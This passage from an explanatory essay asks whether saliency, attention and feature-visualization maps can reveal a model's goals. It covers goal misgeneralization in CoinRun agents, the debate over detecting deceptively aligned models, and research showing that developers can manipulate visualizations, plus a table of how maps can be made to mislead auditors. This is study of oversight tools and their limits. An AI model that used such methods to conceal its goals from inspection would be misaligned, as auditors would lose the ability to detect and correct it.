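The stricter sense is the relevant one for an audit. An auditor reads a map to forecast what the model will do on other inputs, and two maps that fit the same prediction but mark different words lead to different forecasts. Wiegreffe and Pinter are still right about the method, because swapping weights by hand shows that other weights can produce the same prediction, but not that the original weights were arbitrary.

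### Attention sinks

Researchers have reopened the dispute for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. Such a model feeds the image and question tokens to one transformer, and the attention map for an answer shows how much weight each image token receives.

Much of that attention weight falls on parts of the image irrelevant to the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang et al., 2025) reported that a few image tokens, called visual attention sinks, attract high attention whatever the text is about, and that removing them did not hurt the model's performance. A common explanation for sinks in transformers is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

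*Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) measures how much sinks distort the maps. In tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, averaged attention often peaked outside the target object, and 90 to 100 per cent of those misses landed on a sink. With a generic prompt that named no object, a sink token received roughly 23 to 160 times as much attention as the median image token (4.5 to 7.3 bits more).

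The paper's remedy compares attention under two prompts. Treat the logit (the number that goes into softmax) of image token $j$ as $s_j + r_j(q)$, where $s_j$ is the same for every prompt and $r_j(q)$ depends on the question $q$. For a sink, $s_j$ is very large. With $Z(q)$ for the sum in the denominator of softmax and $q_0$ for the generic prompt,

$$\log \frac{a_j(q)}{a_j(q_0)} = r_j(q) - r_j(q_0) - \log\frac{Z(q)}{Z(q_0)}.$$

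The shared term $s_j$ cancels, and the last term doesn't affect the order of the tokens because it is the same for all of them. With this score, only 0 to 18 per cent of the misses fell on a sink.

Erasing the brightest spots is riskier. It helped in *Bits, Not Boxes*, where it raised the share of correct hits by 0.13 to 0.50. But *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) zeroed every token with more than 10 or 100 times the uniform weight on 100 images from V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. In some models, 25 to 86 per cent of the tokens above the threshold lay inside the object the question was about, so erasing them erased the target. Editing the model's keys removed the sinks more selectively, and the map then often highlighted the right object while the model behaved much as before.

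Both papers count a map as good when it lands on the object that the question names. A person would look there, but the model may be using something else. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images and traced which tokens restored the original answer. Some tokens had large effects. In Qwen-2.5, the strongest of the top-ranked tokens made an average contribution of 0.54 under one kind of corruption and 0.80 under another. Yet these tokens did not consistently lie on the object. A faithful map of such a model would look wrong to a human reader, who would accept a map from a method tuned to land on objects even if the model didn't rely on them.

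### Masking what the map marks

A better test of faithfulness is to remove the marked region and see whether the answer changes. *Decompose, Look, and Reason (2026)* applies this test to a model with a component built to find the relevant part of an image. The model answers 83.8 per cent of the V\* questions correctly. Hiding randomly chosen regions lowered that to 77.7 per cent, while hiding the same number of regions with the highest attention lowered it to 36.5 per cent. So attention can be faithful, at least where designers have trained part of the model to find the relevant region.

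For ordinary models the evidence is mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Hiding the 30 per cent of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Hiding almost any 30 per cent of an image is likely to lower accuracy somewhat, so the figure means little without a control that hides randomly chosen patches.

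Their main result concerns a different use of the maps, which is judging whether an answer is right. Over 3,090 pooled examples, there was almost no correlation between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was right (0.001, with a confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036), although many people assume that a sharply focused map indicates a trustworthy answer. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which has some of the same authors and uses the same three models, trained a classifier on 11 measurements of each attention map and the correct labels, and the classifier predicted right and wrong answers with 52 to 55 per cent accuracy. A larger classifier fitted to one architecture did better, with an AUROC of 0.725 (the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one).

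The maps can still be faithful despite this, since a model can attend strongly to the right region and misread it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) documents a related failure in which the deep layers of several models often attend to the correct evidence even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting the regions those layers attended to improved the models' answers. An auditor who saw only the map would probably conclude that the model had based its answer on that evidence.

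Whether attention weights reflect what the model computes also depends on where and when the auditor reads them. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut attention to the image at different stages by setting the attention logits to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on counting tasks with artificial scenes and on real photographs. When the model gave only a short final answer, cutting its attention to the image during the answer did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell when they cut attention from the question tokens to the image in the earlier layers. The image information the model needed had apparently moved into the question tokens before the answer began, so an attention map drawn from the answer would have shown weights that made no difference to accuracy.

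The pattern changed when the model reasoned step by step, and cutting attention from the start of the response lowered accuracy on the artificial scenes. Cutting it from 32 tokens into the response still caused about two thirds of the loss, while cutting it from 64 tokens had only a small effect. When the investigators supplied the objects' colours as text, the model no longer needed the image. Osaka and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a zero effect, because other pathways can compensate for the missing one.

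### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026), from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Edge Hill University, builds a black-box map from the model's answers to simple questions, without using attention weights.

1. Cut the image into eight horizontal strips and eight vertical ones.
2. Show the model each strip alone, and ask whether the thing in the query is present.
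3. Record the probability of "yes" relative to "no", which gives $p_i^{\text{row}}$ for row $i$ and $p_j^{\text{col}}$ for column $j$.
4. Give the cell where they cross the score $M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$.

This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. It also tests whether a strip is sufficient on its own, while occlusion tests whether a patch is necessary when the rest of the image stays visible. Under occlusion, two patches that hold the same information can therefore both score zero.

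The team compared the methods on Qwen3-VL-4B with two tests. To measure agreement, they asked the model to point at an object and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. In the deletion test, they greyed out the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations. T-MM weights attention by gradients.

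| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| T-MM | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails both tests. The GQA results support this, since deleting the cells that attention ranked highest did less harm than deleting random ones, but on TextVQA attention did more than twice as well as chance. The result also depends on the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the next size up in the same family, attention reached an AUC of 0.634 and was the strongest of the rival methods. The paper attributes the low score on the smaller model to attention sinks.

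The team tested its own tool, and the agreement test favours that tool because pointing at an object is nearly the same task as saying whether a strip contains it, whereas attention weights serve everything the model does. The deletion test is fairer, and on it the tool's lead over occlusion nearly disappears in the three other models, one of which has 30 billion parameters: 51.1 against 50.3 per cent, 45.8 against 45.0, and 50.4 against 50.0. The tool's main remaining advantage over occlusion is that it needs less computation.

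Differences between inputs may matter as much as differences between models. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Xurui Song and colleagues, 2026) found that attention is faithful for only some inputs, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. If so, an auditor could learn little about a particular map from a benchmark average and would have to run a deletion test on that image.

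*AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also runs on closed models, and the paper includes example maps for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol made through the public interface. But the map records answers to new questions about strips, and the model may have reached its original answer some other way. The map's peak does not predict whether the model needed the image at all (the AUC was 0.49, which is chance). A radiologist who suspects that a model is answering from the wording of the question would do better to give it a blank image and ask again.

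## Whether knowing where a model looks reveals what it pursues

Even a perfectly faithful map can fail to show what goal a model is pursuing. An auditor can ask which parts of the input influenced an output, what the model detected there, and what goal it uses that information to pursue. Saliency and attention maps address where the influence came from, and feature visualization addresses what the model detected. The second premise is that an auditor can also learn the model's goal from these images.

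In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem that appeared at random places in a maze. They then put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star. A good saliency map drawn during training would presumably have marked the gem whether the agent was pursuing yellow things or gems, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Even an auditor who knew that the agent detects yellow would have to find out whether it heads for yellow objects, avoids them or uses them as landmarks.

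Koch and colleagues define a goal by behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They don't assume that the network stores the goal anywhere. Such a goal is a pattern across many situations, including some that haven't come up yet, while a saliency map describes one output in one situation. Some networks may also represent a goal explicitly. An auditor might then find that representation, but would have to distinguish it from those of things the network merely detects.

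### Different models with identical maps

The input gradient at $x$ depends only on the model's outputs in a small neighbourhood of $x$, so two models that agree throughout that neighbourhood have the same gradient map at $x$, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Integrated Gradients and occlusion also use outputs further from $x$, but two models that agree on those outputs too still get identical maps.

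Take two models that each read two numbers:

$$f_A(x) = x_1, \qquad f_B(x) = x_1 + 5\max(0,\; x_2 - 10).$$

The models are identical until $x_2$ exceeds 10. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, they compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient at (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients at (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Output at (3, 12) | 3 | 13 |
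| Gradient at (3, 12) | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients at (3, 12) | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |

If $x_2$ is below 10 in every input that the auditor examines, no number of these maps will distinguish the models. The maps differ at $(3, 12)$, but an auditor who has that input can run both models and compare their outputs, 3 and 13. Two separately trained networks would hardly ever agree this exactly, but the example shows that a clean set of maps can't rule out a model that behaves differently in circumstances the auditor never tried.

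The argument does not always apply to tools that use a model's internals. Suppose model B is a small network with a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 10)$ and feeds the output with weight 5. An auditor who reads the weights can see the unit and its effect without ever having an input with $x_2$ above 10. Feature visualization finds the unit only if the auditor maximizes the number that enters the ReLU, $x_2 - 10$, whose slope in the direction of $x_2$ is 1 everywhere. A search that starts at $(3, 1)$ and maximizes the model's output will increase $x_1$ forever, because the output's slope in the direction of $x_2$ is zero. Maximizing the unit's activation fails too, since the activation is also flat there. Grad-CAM also uses internals, but only their values on the audited input, where this unit's activation is zero and adds nothing to the heatmap.

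To use pictures of a network's internals, the auditor needs the weights, and has to find one unit among perhaps millions and work out what it is for. Unlike Integrated Gradients, these pictures can also differ between networks that behave identically on every input. For example, a network could contain the same suspicious unit with an outgoing weight of zero, and its picture would look just as alarming even though the unit had no effect on the output.

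### The CoinRun agents

Researchers can test this premise on game-playing agents by changing the game and seeing what the agent goes after. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* presents saliency maps as a way to tell whether an agent makes decisions "for the right or wrong reasons", and reports that the maps helped non-experts reason about agents. The game CoinRun allows a closer check because one team studied an agent's internals before another team found out what such agents pursue.

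In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. The network takes one 64 by 64 image at a time and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. The only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin, so the value estimate amounts to the probability of getting it, with a small discount for delay.

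They applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. Write the value estimate as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the list of activations in that layer and $F$ is the rest of the network. The attribution is then

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, so each one is a share of the forecast. Hilton and colleagues grouped these shares into a few directions in activation space and labelled each direction by looking at the game images that activated it most. The labels included buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and coins. Their interface draws the shares over the game as "good news" and "bad news", and the coin usually appears as good news.

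The researchers tested the labels by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen direction. They did this for two hazards and ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent and left other failures about the same. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, since the unedited agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them when they were invisible. The edits are still good causal evidence about what the network detects. The researchers did not make the same edit for the coin. An agent that ignores coins would have finished ordinary levels just as well without the coin direction, so that edit might have exposed the proxy goal.

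Koch and colleagues instead exposed the problem with a behavioural test in 2021, when they moved the coin. They also tested the network Hilton's team had published, and it ran past the coin as their own agents did. They turned to interpretability only afterwards, to explain why an agent that seemed to value the coin would ignore it.

The maps gave Koch and colleagues a partial answer. In levels with a moved coin, the coin generally lost its positive attribution. Several directions now responded to coins, but they also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the team found this inconclusive. The comparison is complicated by a difference in versions, since Hilton and colleagues had trained their network on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later, slightly different one. Gradient maps of the value estimate gave large scores to the end wall and only occasionally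 to the coin, in both ordinary and altered levels. But the signs were hard to interpret, since even a buzzsaw sometimes got a positive score, so the team relied on the size of the scores. From the maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. A graph of the value estimate over one run was clearer, showing that the estimate rose far more when the end wall came into view than it did for the coin.

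The original interface may have been right about the value estimate, which at one point jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. But the network's actions come from its policy output, not from the value estimate. In ordinary levels, a coin is an excellent sign that the agent is about to succeed, even if the agent is only running to the right.

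*Understanding RL Vision* even named the source of the confusion, though only to explain attributions with unexpected signs. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose that the forecast should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall. With $c$ and $w$ equal to 1 when the coin and the wall are visible, the three versions are

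$$V_1 = c + w, \qquad V_2 = 3c - w, \qquad V_3 = 2w.$$

All three give 2 whenever the coin and wall appear together, so ordinary levels can't distinguish them. Their gradients differ because a gradient measures the effect of changing the coin while the wall stays the same, which never happens in training. A map can therefore contain information about a proxy that normal behaviour doesn't reveal. Koch and colleagues' maps of ordinary levels fit this, with large scores on the end wall. Someone might have noticed the wall before anyone moved the coin, but only if they had already wondered whether it mattered.

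Feature visualization was the natural way to avoid these limits because it doesn't depend on the inputs the agent happens to meet, but beyond the first layer of this network it produced only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried penalties on extreme colours, different objectives, added noise and randomly generated game graphics, and none of it helped. They suspect that the network relies on small configurations of pixels that mean nothing outside the game, because CoinRun demands little visual skill. They used real game images instead, but this makes the results depend again on coincidences in the training environment. Their coin direction, for instance, also responded to a marker in the corner of the screen that shows the agent moving right at full speed.

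The clean directions also came from only one layer, the third of five convolutional layers, which detects objects. Higher layers, where one might expect to find anything like a goal, seemed to contain mixtures of objects that Hilton and colleagues couldn't decipher. They propose that readable features appear where training is varied enough, a hypothesis they call "highly unproven", and CoinRun varies little besides the arrangement of objects.

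Behavioural tests also need careful interpretation. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after the experimenters moved it, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the first figure could be mistaken for evidence of a fairly strong interest in coins. The difference between the two may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since an agent that crosses the whole level will run into many coins by accident.

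Changing the training levels reduced the problem without any need for pictures. Koch and colleagues trained further agents on sets of levels in which 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent had a randomly placed coin, and the agents ignored the coin less often as the share rose. In the replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over just the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. To make either change, developers have to suspect that the coin and the end of the level are worth separating in training. An interface that lists the objects behind a forecast could at least suggest which features to separate, and this may be the best use for such pictures in an audit for goals.

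### When the right place is evidence of the right reason

For image classifiers, people often know in advance where the evidence should be. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, uses this knowledge to compute a score in three steps. "Alignment" here means the overlap between a model's saliency maps and the regions people consider relevant, and does not concern the model's goals.

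1. For each image, mark the region $H$ that a person would use, such as the mouth when the task is to detect a smile.
2. Draw a saliency map and keep its brightest part, $S$. Compute the overlap $|H \cap S| / |H \cup S|$, or just record whether the single brightest point lies in $H$.
3. Average the result over the whole dataset.

They tested it on pairs of classifiers, where one classifier in each pair relied on a spurious cue. For handwritten digits, the cue was a small coloured square in the corner whose colour corresponded to the digit. For smiles, it was hair colour, because they selected training photographs in which nearly everyone with black hair was smiling and almost no one with blond hair was.

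| Classifier | Accuracy with the cue present | Accuracy when the cue is useless | Brightest point in the expected region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sound | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, relies on colour | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, sound | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, relies on hair | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% |

On images like those in training, the faulty classifiers were slightly more accurate than the sound ones. The saliency score separated them clearly without anyone having to guess the cue. An accuracy test could separate them only after someone thought to randomize the colours or balance the hair.

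The strength of a hit in the right region as evidence that a model is sound depends on how often a faulty model would also score one. For the digits, the sound classifier scored a hit about 15 times as often as the faulty one (69.9 against 4.8 per cent), so a hit is strong evidence. For smiles, a miss is much weaker evidence of a fault. The faulty classifier always missed the mouth, but the sound one also missed it in 73.7 per cent of images, so a single miss is only about 1.4 times as likely from the faulty one. Bang and colleagues suggest that the sound model may be using the cheeks and eyes, which are also reasonable signs of a smile.

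The experimenters chose cues that lie outside the expected region. When a cue lies inside it, a saliency map that highlights the region cannot show whether the model relies on the cue. Bang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes apples only by their red colour, because all the apples in its training data were red. Its saliency maps would always highlight the apple, and so would those of a classifier that had learned what apples look like. The yellow gem in the maze presents the same problem for an agent.

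Measuring against a very large region has a similar effect. The team trained three more smile classifiers on balanced data, all with an accuracy of 92 or 93 per cent. The brightest point fell on the mouth in 84 per cent of images for one classifier and in 0.2 per cent for another, which mostly relied on the nose. When the region was the skin of the whole face, all three scored above 99 per cent, which hid this difference.

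The score was harder to interpret in a survey of 195 ImageNet classifiers with between one and 200 million parameters. Some accurate models had low scores, and some inaccurate models had high ones. The score also did not predict how well the models adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, although a model that uses human reasons might be expected to cope better with a new task. CIFAR-100 may be a poor test because its pictures usually contain a single object, which gives a model few chances to rely on the wrong part of the image. Scores also depended on the saliency method, with overlap ranging from 0 to 0.2 for plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their gradient maps form rectangular patches. An auditor can therefore compare similar models using the same method, but can't set one pass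 mark for all models and methods.

*Seeing but Not Believing* found that a model can also look in the right place and still answer wrongly, so looking there doesn't show that it used the evidence well.

Looking in the right place is good evidence that a model has the right reason if the map is faithful, the marked region is tight but includes every legitimate clue, and the clues behind the likely wrong reasons lie outside it. These conditions could hold for an agent in a simple game. In CoinRun, a region drawn closely around the coin would leave out the end wall, and the maps of Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent would have scored badly on it. The conditions are much harder to meet for a general-purpose model that writes text or carries out a long task. Nobody can mark in advance the part of a prompt that an honest model would read and a dishonest one would ignore, since both have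 to read the same instructions.

### Searching a list of features for a goal

An auditor could instead search everything a model has learned to represent for something dangerous, an approach Neel Nanda calls enumerative safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that this strategy is "doomed from the start", mainly because no feature is good or bad in itself. If the feature visualization for channel 127 in layer 53 looks like a gun, the feature could belong to a dangerous system, such as a weapon, or to a security camera that needs to recognize guns.

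The gun picture shows what the model responds to, but not what goal that response serves. To investigate the goal, an auditor has to trace what the feature makes the model do, much as Hilton and colleagues did when they removed the buzzsaw direction and counted collisions. Olah hopes to build up from features to circuits in this way. Segerie regards that as the same strategy under another name, because the properties that make a model dangerous are broad abilities such as hacking, flattery or awareness of its own situation. Situational awareness, for example, probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and the needs of its users. Each of these is harmless and useful, and removing them would make the model worse at its job. Some of the thinking can also happen outside the network. A model might just look up a recipe and follow it, and a picture of its internals would not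 show what the recipe was for.

Segerie also observes that several well-known successes of interpretability started from a visible difference in behaviour. In one, researchers had a network that generated pictures of churches, often with trees. They marked the trees, found the units most responsible for them and switched those units off, and the trees disappeared. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly would give researchers no visible difference to start from.

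Hubinger argues, in a passage that Segerie quotes from *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, that a deceptively aligned model might not be thinking about deception when an auditor looks inside it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. It may behave well because good behaviour is a sensible general policy while somebody else is in charge.

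Model B has a unit for the exceptional case, which is in the weights even when inactive, so a patient enough auditor can find it. In Hubinger's case there may be no such unit. The model would work out what to do when the opportunity arose, using the same general abilities it uses for ordinary work. An auditor would have to find what the model's good behaviour depends on and judge from that how it would act in a situation it has never met.

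Segerie concluded that researchers should put more effort into other approaches, such as adversarial testing and small models built to show deception. Hubinger disagreed, replying that he thinks detecting and preventing deception is even harder without interpretability.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the way Segerie argued. He replied below the post that breakthroughs make things possible that nobody could have described beforehand. Galileo, for example, could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo considers interpretability the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thinks is how people will make AI safe by design. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research programme, and that the only way to judge one is to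 examine what it can do.

Ngo makes a good case for continuing the research, but it doesn't help a developer decide this month whether to release a model, because that decision depends on what existing tools can show. Segerie's objections bear directly on the decision, but they are mostly arguments from principle. The one goal-like case he found promising was work on a maze-solving network, which he took as a sign that researchers might be able to locate a system's goal and redirect it without understanding the rest of the model. He doubted that this could work reliably against deception.

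In a later review of his own post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he saw more chance of progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This weakens one of his original objections, that single units often respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor would have to search endlessly through combinations of units. He still sees big problems with the method. A better dictionary would give the auditor a feature that responds more specifically to guns, but the auditor would still have to find out what the model does with it.

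## Whether the pictures can be made to mislead

So far the pictures have misled viewers by accident. The third premise is that they stay accurate even when the model, or someone who trained it, has a reason to mislead the viewer. A misleading picture can come from four sources.

| Source | What it requires | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| An altered input | Control over the images that the auditor examines | Altered images fooled an early visualization method |
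| A developer with something to hide | Access to the weights, and a motive | Several demonstrations in the laboratory |
| Training that rewards good-looking maps | A reward computed from the map, with no bad intent | Several such rewards, one of which rose mainly because the model's text changed |
| A model that itself conceals | A goal to hide, some grasp of the inspection, and internals that look innocent | Apparently no case involving visual tools |

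Altered inputs matter least in an audit before release, because the auditors choose the inputs themselves, but they would matter more if auditors made maps for images sent in by strangers. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes the 2015 result on an early visualization method in its survey of past work. The paper's own experiments are about manipulation by the developer.

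### A developer with something to hide

Suppose a company finds that its classifier uses gender to make decisions, and that removing this bias lowers accuracy. The company then has a reason to hide the bias from a regulator. If it tried, would feature visualization still expose the bias?

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula for unreliability describes the opposite case, in which two units $u$ and $v$ behave differently but the method $m$ gives them the same picture, so $m(u) = m(v)$.

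The team produced both failures. In Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), they changed the visualizations of the whole last layer while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. An auditor might notice either change, because 512 matching pictures look suspicious and the picture for each last-layer unit can be compared with the unit's known class. A plausible but false picture of a hidden unit would be harder to spot.

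In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) replaced a feature's visualization with an image of their choice without altering the model's architecture or greatly reducing its performance. They assumed the manipulator knows how the auditor starts the search that produces the visualization, and they also report a defence. Other researchers have manipulated saliency maps, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed, by training rival models, that attention maps can change while predictions stay the same.

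Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for a third party that did not train the model. They present their altered networks as a proof of concept, and they don't know whether a real developer would alter a network this way.

### How ordinary networks process their own visualizations

Most developers don't tamper with their networks, so the team also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. A feature visualization is supposed to show how a network handles natural images. If an image synthesized for the class "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, the network should process it much as it processes a photograph of a cat, with roughly the same units active in each layer. The team tested this in four steps.

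1. Choose ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and synthesize ten images for each, by maximizing the unit for that class in the last layer. The last layer suits the test because everyone knows what each of its units should respond to.
2. Run these images and ordinary photographs through the network, and record the activations in every layer. Leave out photographs that the network misclassifies.
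3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a synthesized image and a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). Average each over many pairs.
4. Put the result on a scale where 0 means "no closer than an unrelated photograph" and 1 means "as close as another photograph of the same class":

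$$s = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

For example, if the correlations were 0.5 for the same class, 0.3 for different classes and 0.32 for the synthesized image, $s$ would be 0.1. The team used only a sample of pairs, because comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years.

$s$ was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to synthesized cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a mismatch in early layers, which detect simple patterns, but the mismatch extended into layers that earlier work describes as detecting parts of objects. Two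 other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer suggested that the synthesized images might fail only because they are unlike the training data. The team recomputed the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, a collection with no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, these unfamiliar photographs resembled others of their own class more than the synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs of their class. So an ordinary shift in the data doesn't explain the result, although the team grants that synthesized images may be a much larger shift.

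That possibility makes a low score harder to interpret. Photographs of different things still share features common to photographs, which synthesized images lack. A synthesized image of a cat could therefore share real cat features with cat photographs and still score as no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza does. The paper's conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images is also broader than its evidence, which comes from one layer's units in one network.

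A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthesized picture of a cow in a meadow would pass, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Real photographs that strongly activate the unit pass automatically, but they can mislead in the same way.

### What the strongest response reveals about a unit

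A better search procedure might produce more natural images, but the team also proved a limit that no search can overcome. Let $f$ be the function that a unit computes, with activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization would find the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and the auditor would also know both values:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

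If the auditor understands the unit, they should be able to predict $f(x)$ for a new input $x$. Guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller maximum error.

Two functions of a single input are enough to see why:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

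Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest, 1, at $x = 1$, so an auditor can receive the same visualization for both. At $x = \tfrac12$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least one half for one of them. The auditor can't tell whether the activation at that point is nearer to its highest or its lowest value. Either function is simple enough for a network with one hidden ReLU unit to compute.

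Extra knowledge about the function helps less than one might expect.

| What the auditor knows about $f$ | Can a perfect visualization guarantee good predictions? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize average error | No |
| It only rises or only falls, or consists of straight pieces | No |
| It is convex | No, the guaranteed error is still at least a quarter of the range |
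| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only whether $f(x)$ is nearer the top or the bottom, and only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not always |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

The linear case with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$. But they differ at $(1, 1)$, where the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

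Like the theorem on feature attribution, this one is about the worst case. People have predicted units' responses from visualizations better than chance, which the theorem allows, since a viewer's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit. But the viewer has no known way to tell in advance whether their guesses will suit a given unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training favours well-behaved functions. Among 84 units, they found that units whose gradient direction changed less at the start of the search were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and interpretability). A second measure of linearity showed no such relation, and they call the evidence very preliminary.

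An auditor with the weights can also run the unit on thousands of chosen images and see how it responds between its minimum and maximum. This is close to what the paper recommends. It advises researchers to use feature visualization to explore networks, always alongside other methods such as real images from the dataset, but not to confirm a hypothesis. In an audit, a strange picture is therefore a good reason to investigate a unit, but a harmless-looking one isn't enough to rule out a problem.

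### Training a model to produce good maps

Honest developers can also make a map less trustworthy, by training on it. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, wanted vision-language models to base their reasoning on the relevant part of an image. They used about 8,000 images, each with a question, an answer and a box around the region that matters. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. From each response, the method computes a saliency map of how much the image tokens contribute to the answer by way of the reasoning, with negative contributions set to zero. The reward is the share of the map that lies inside the box:

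$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} M_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} M_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The model can earn one further point for a correct answer and one for the required format. For every question, the training procedure samples eight responses and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

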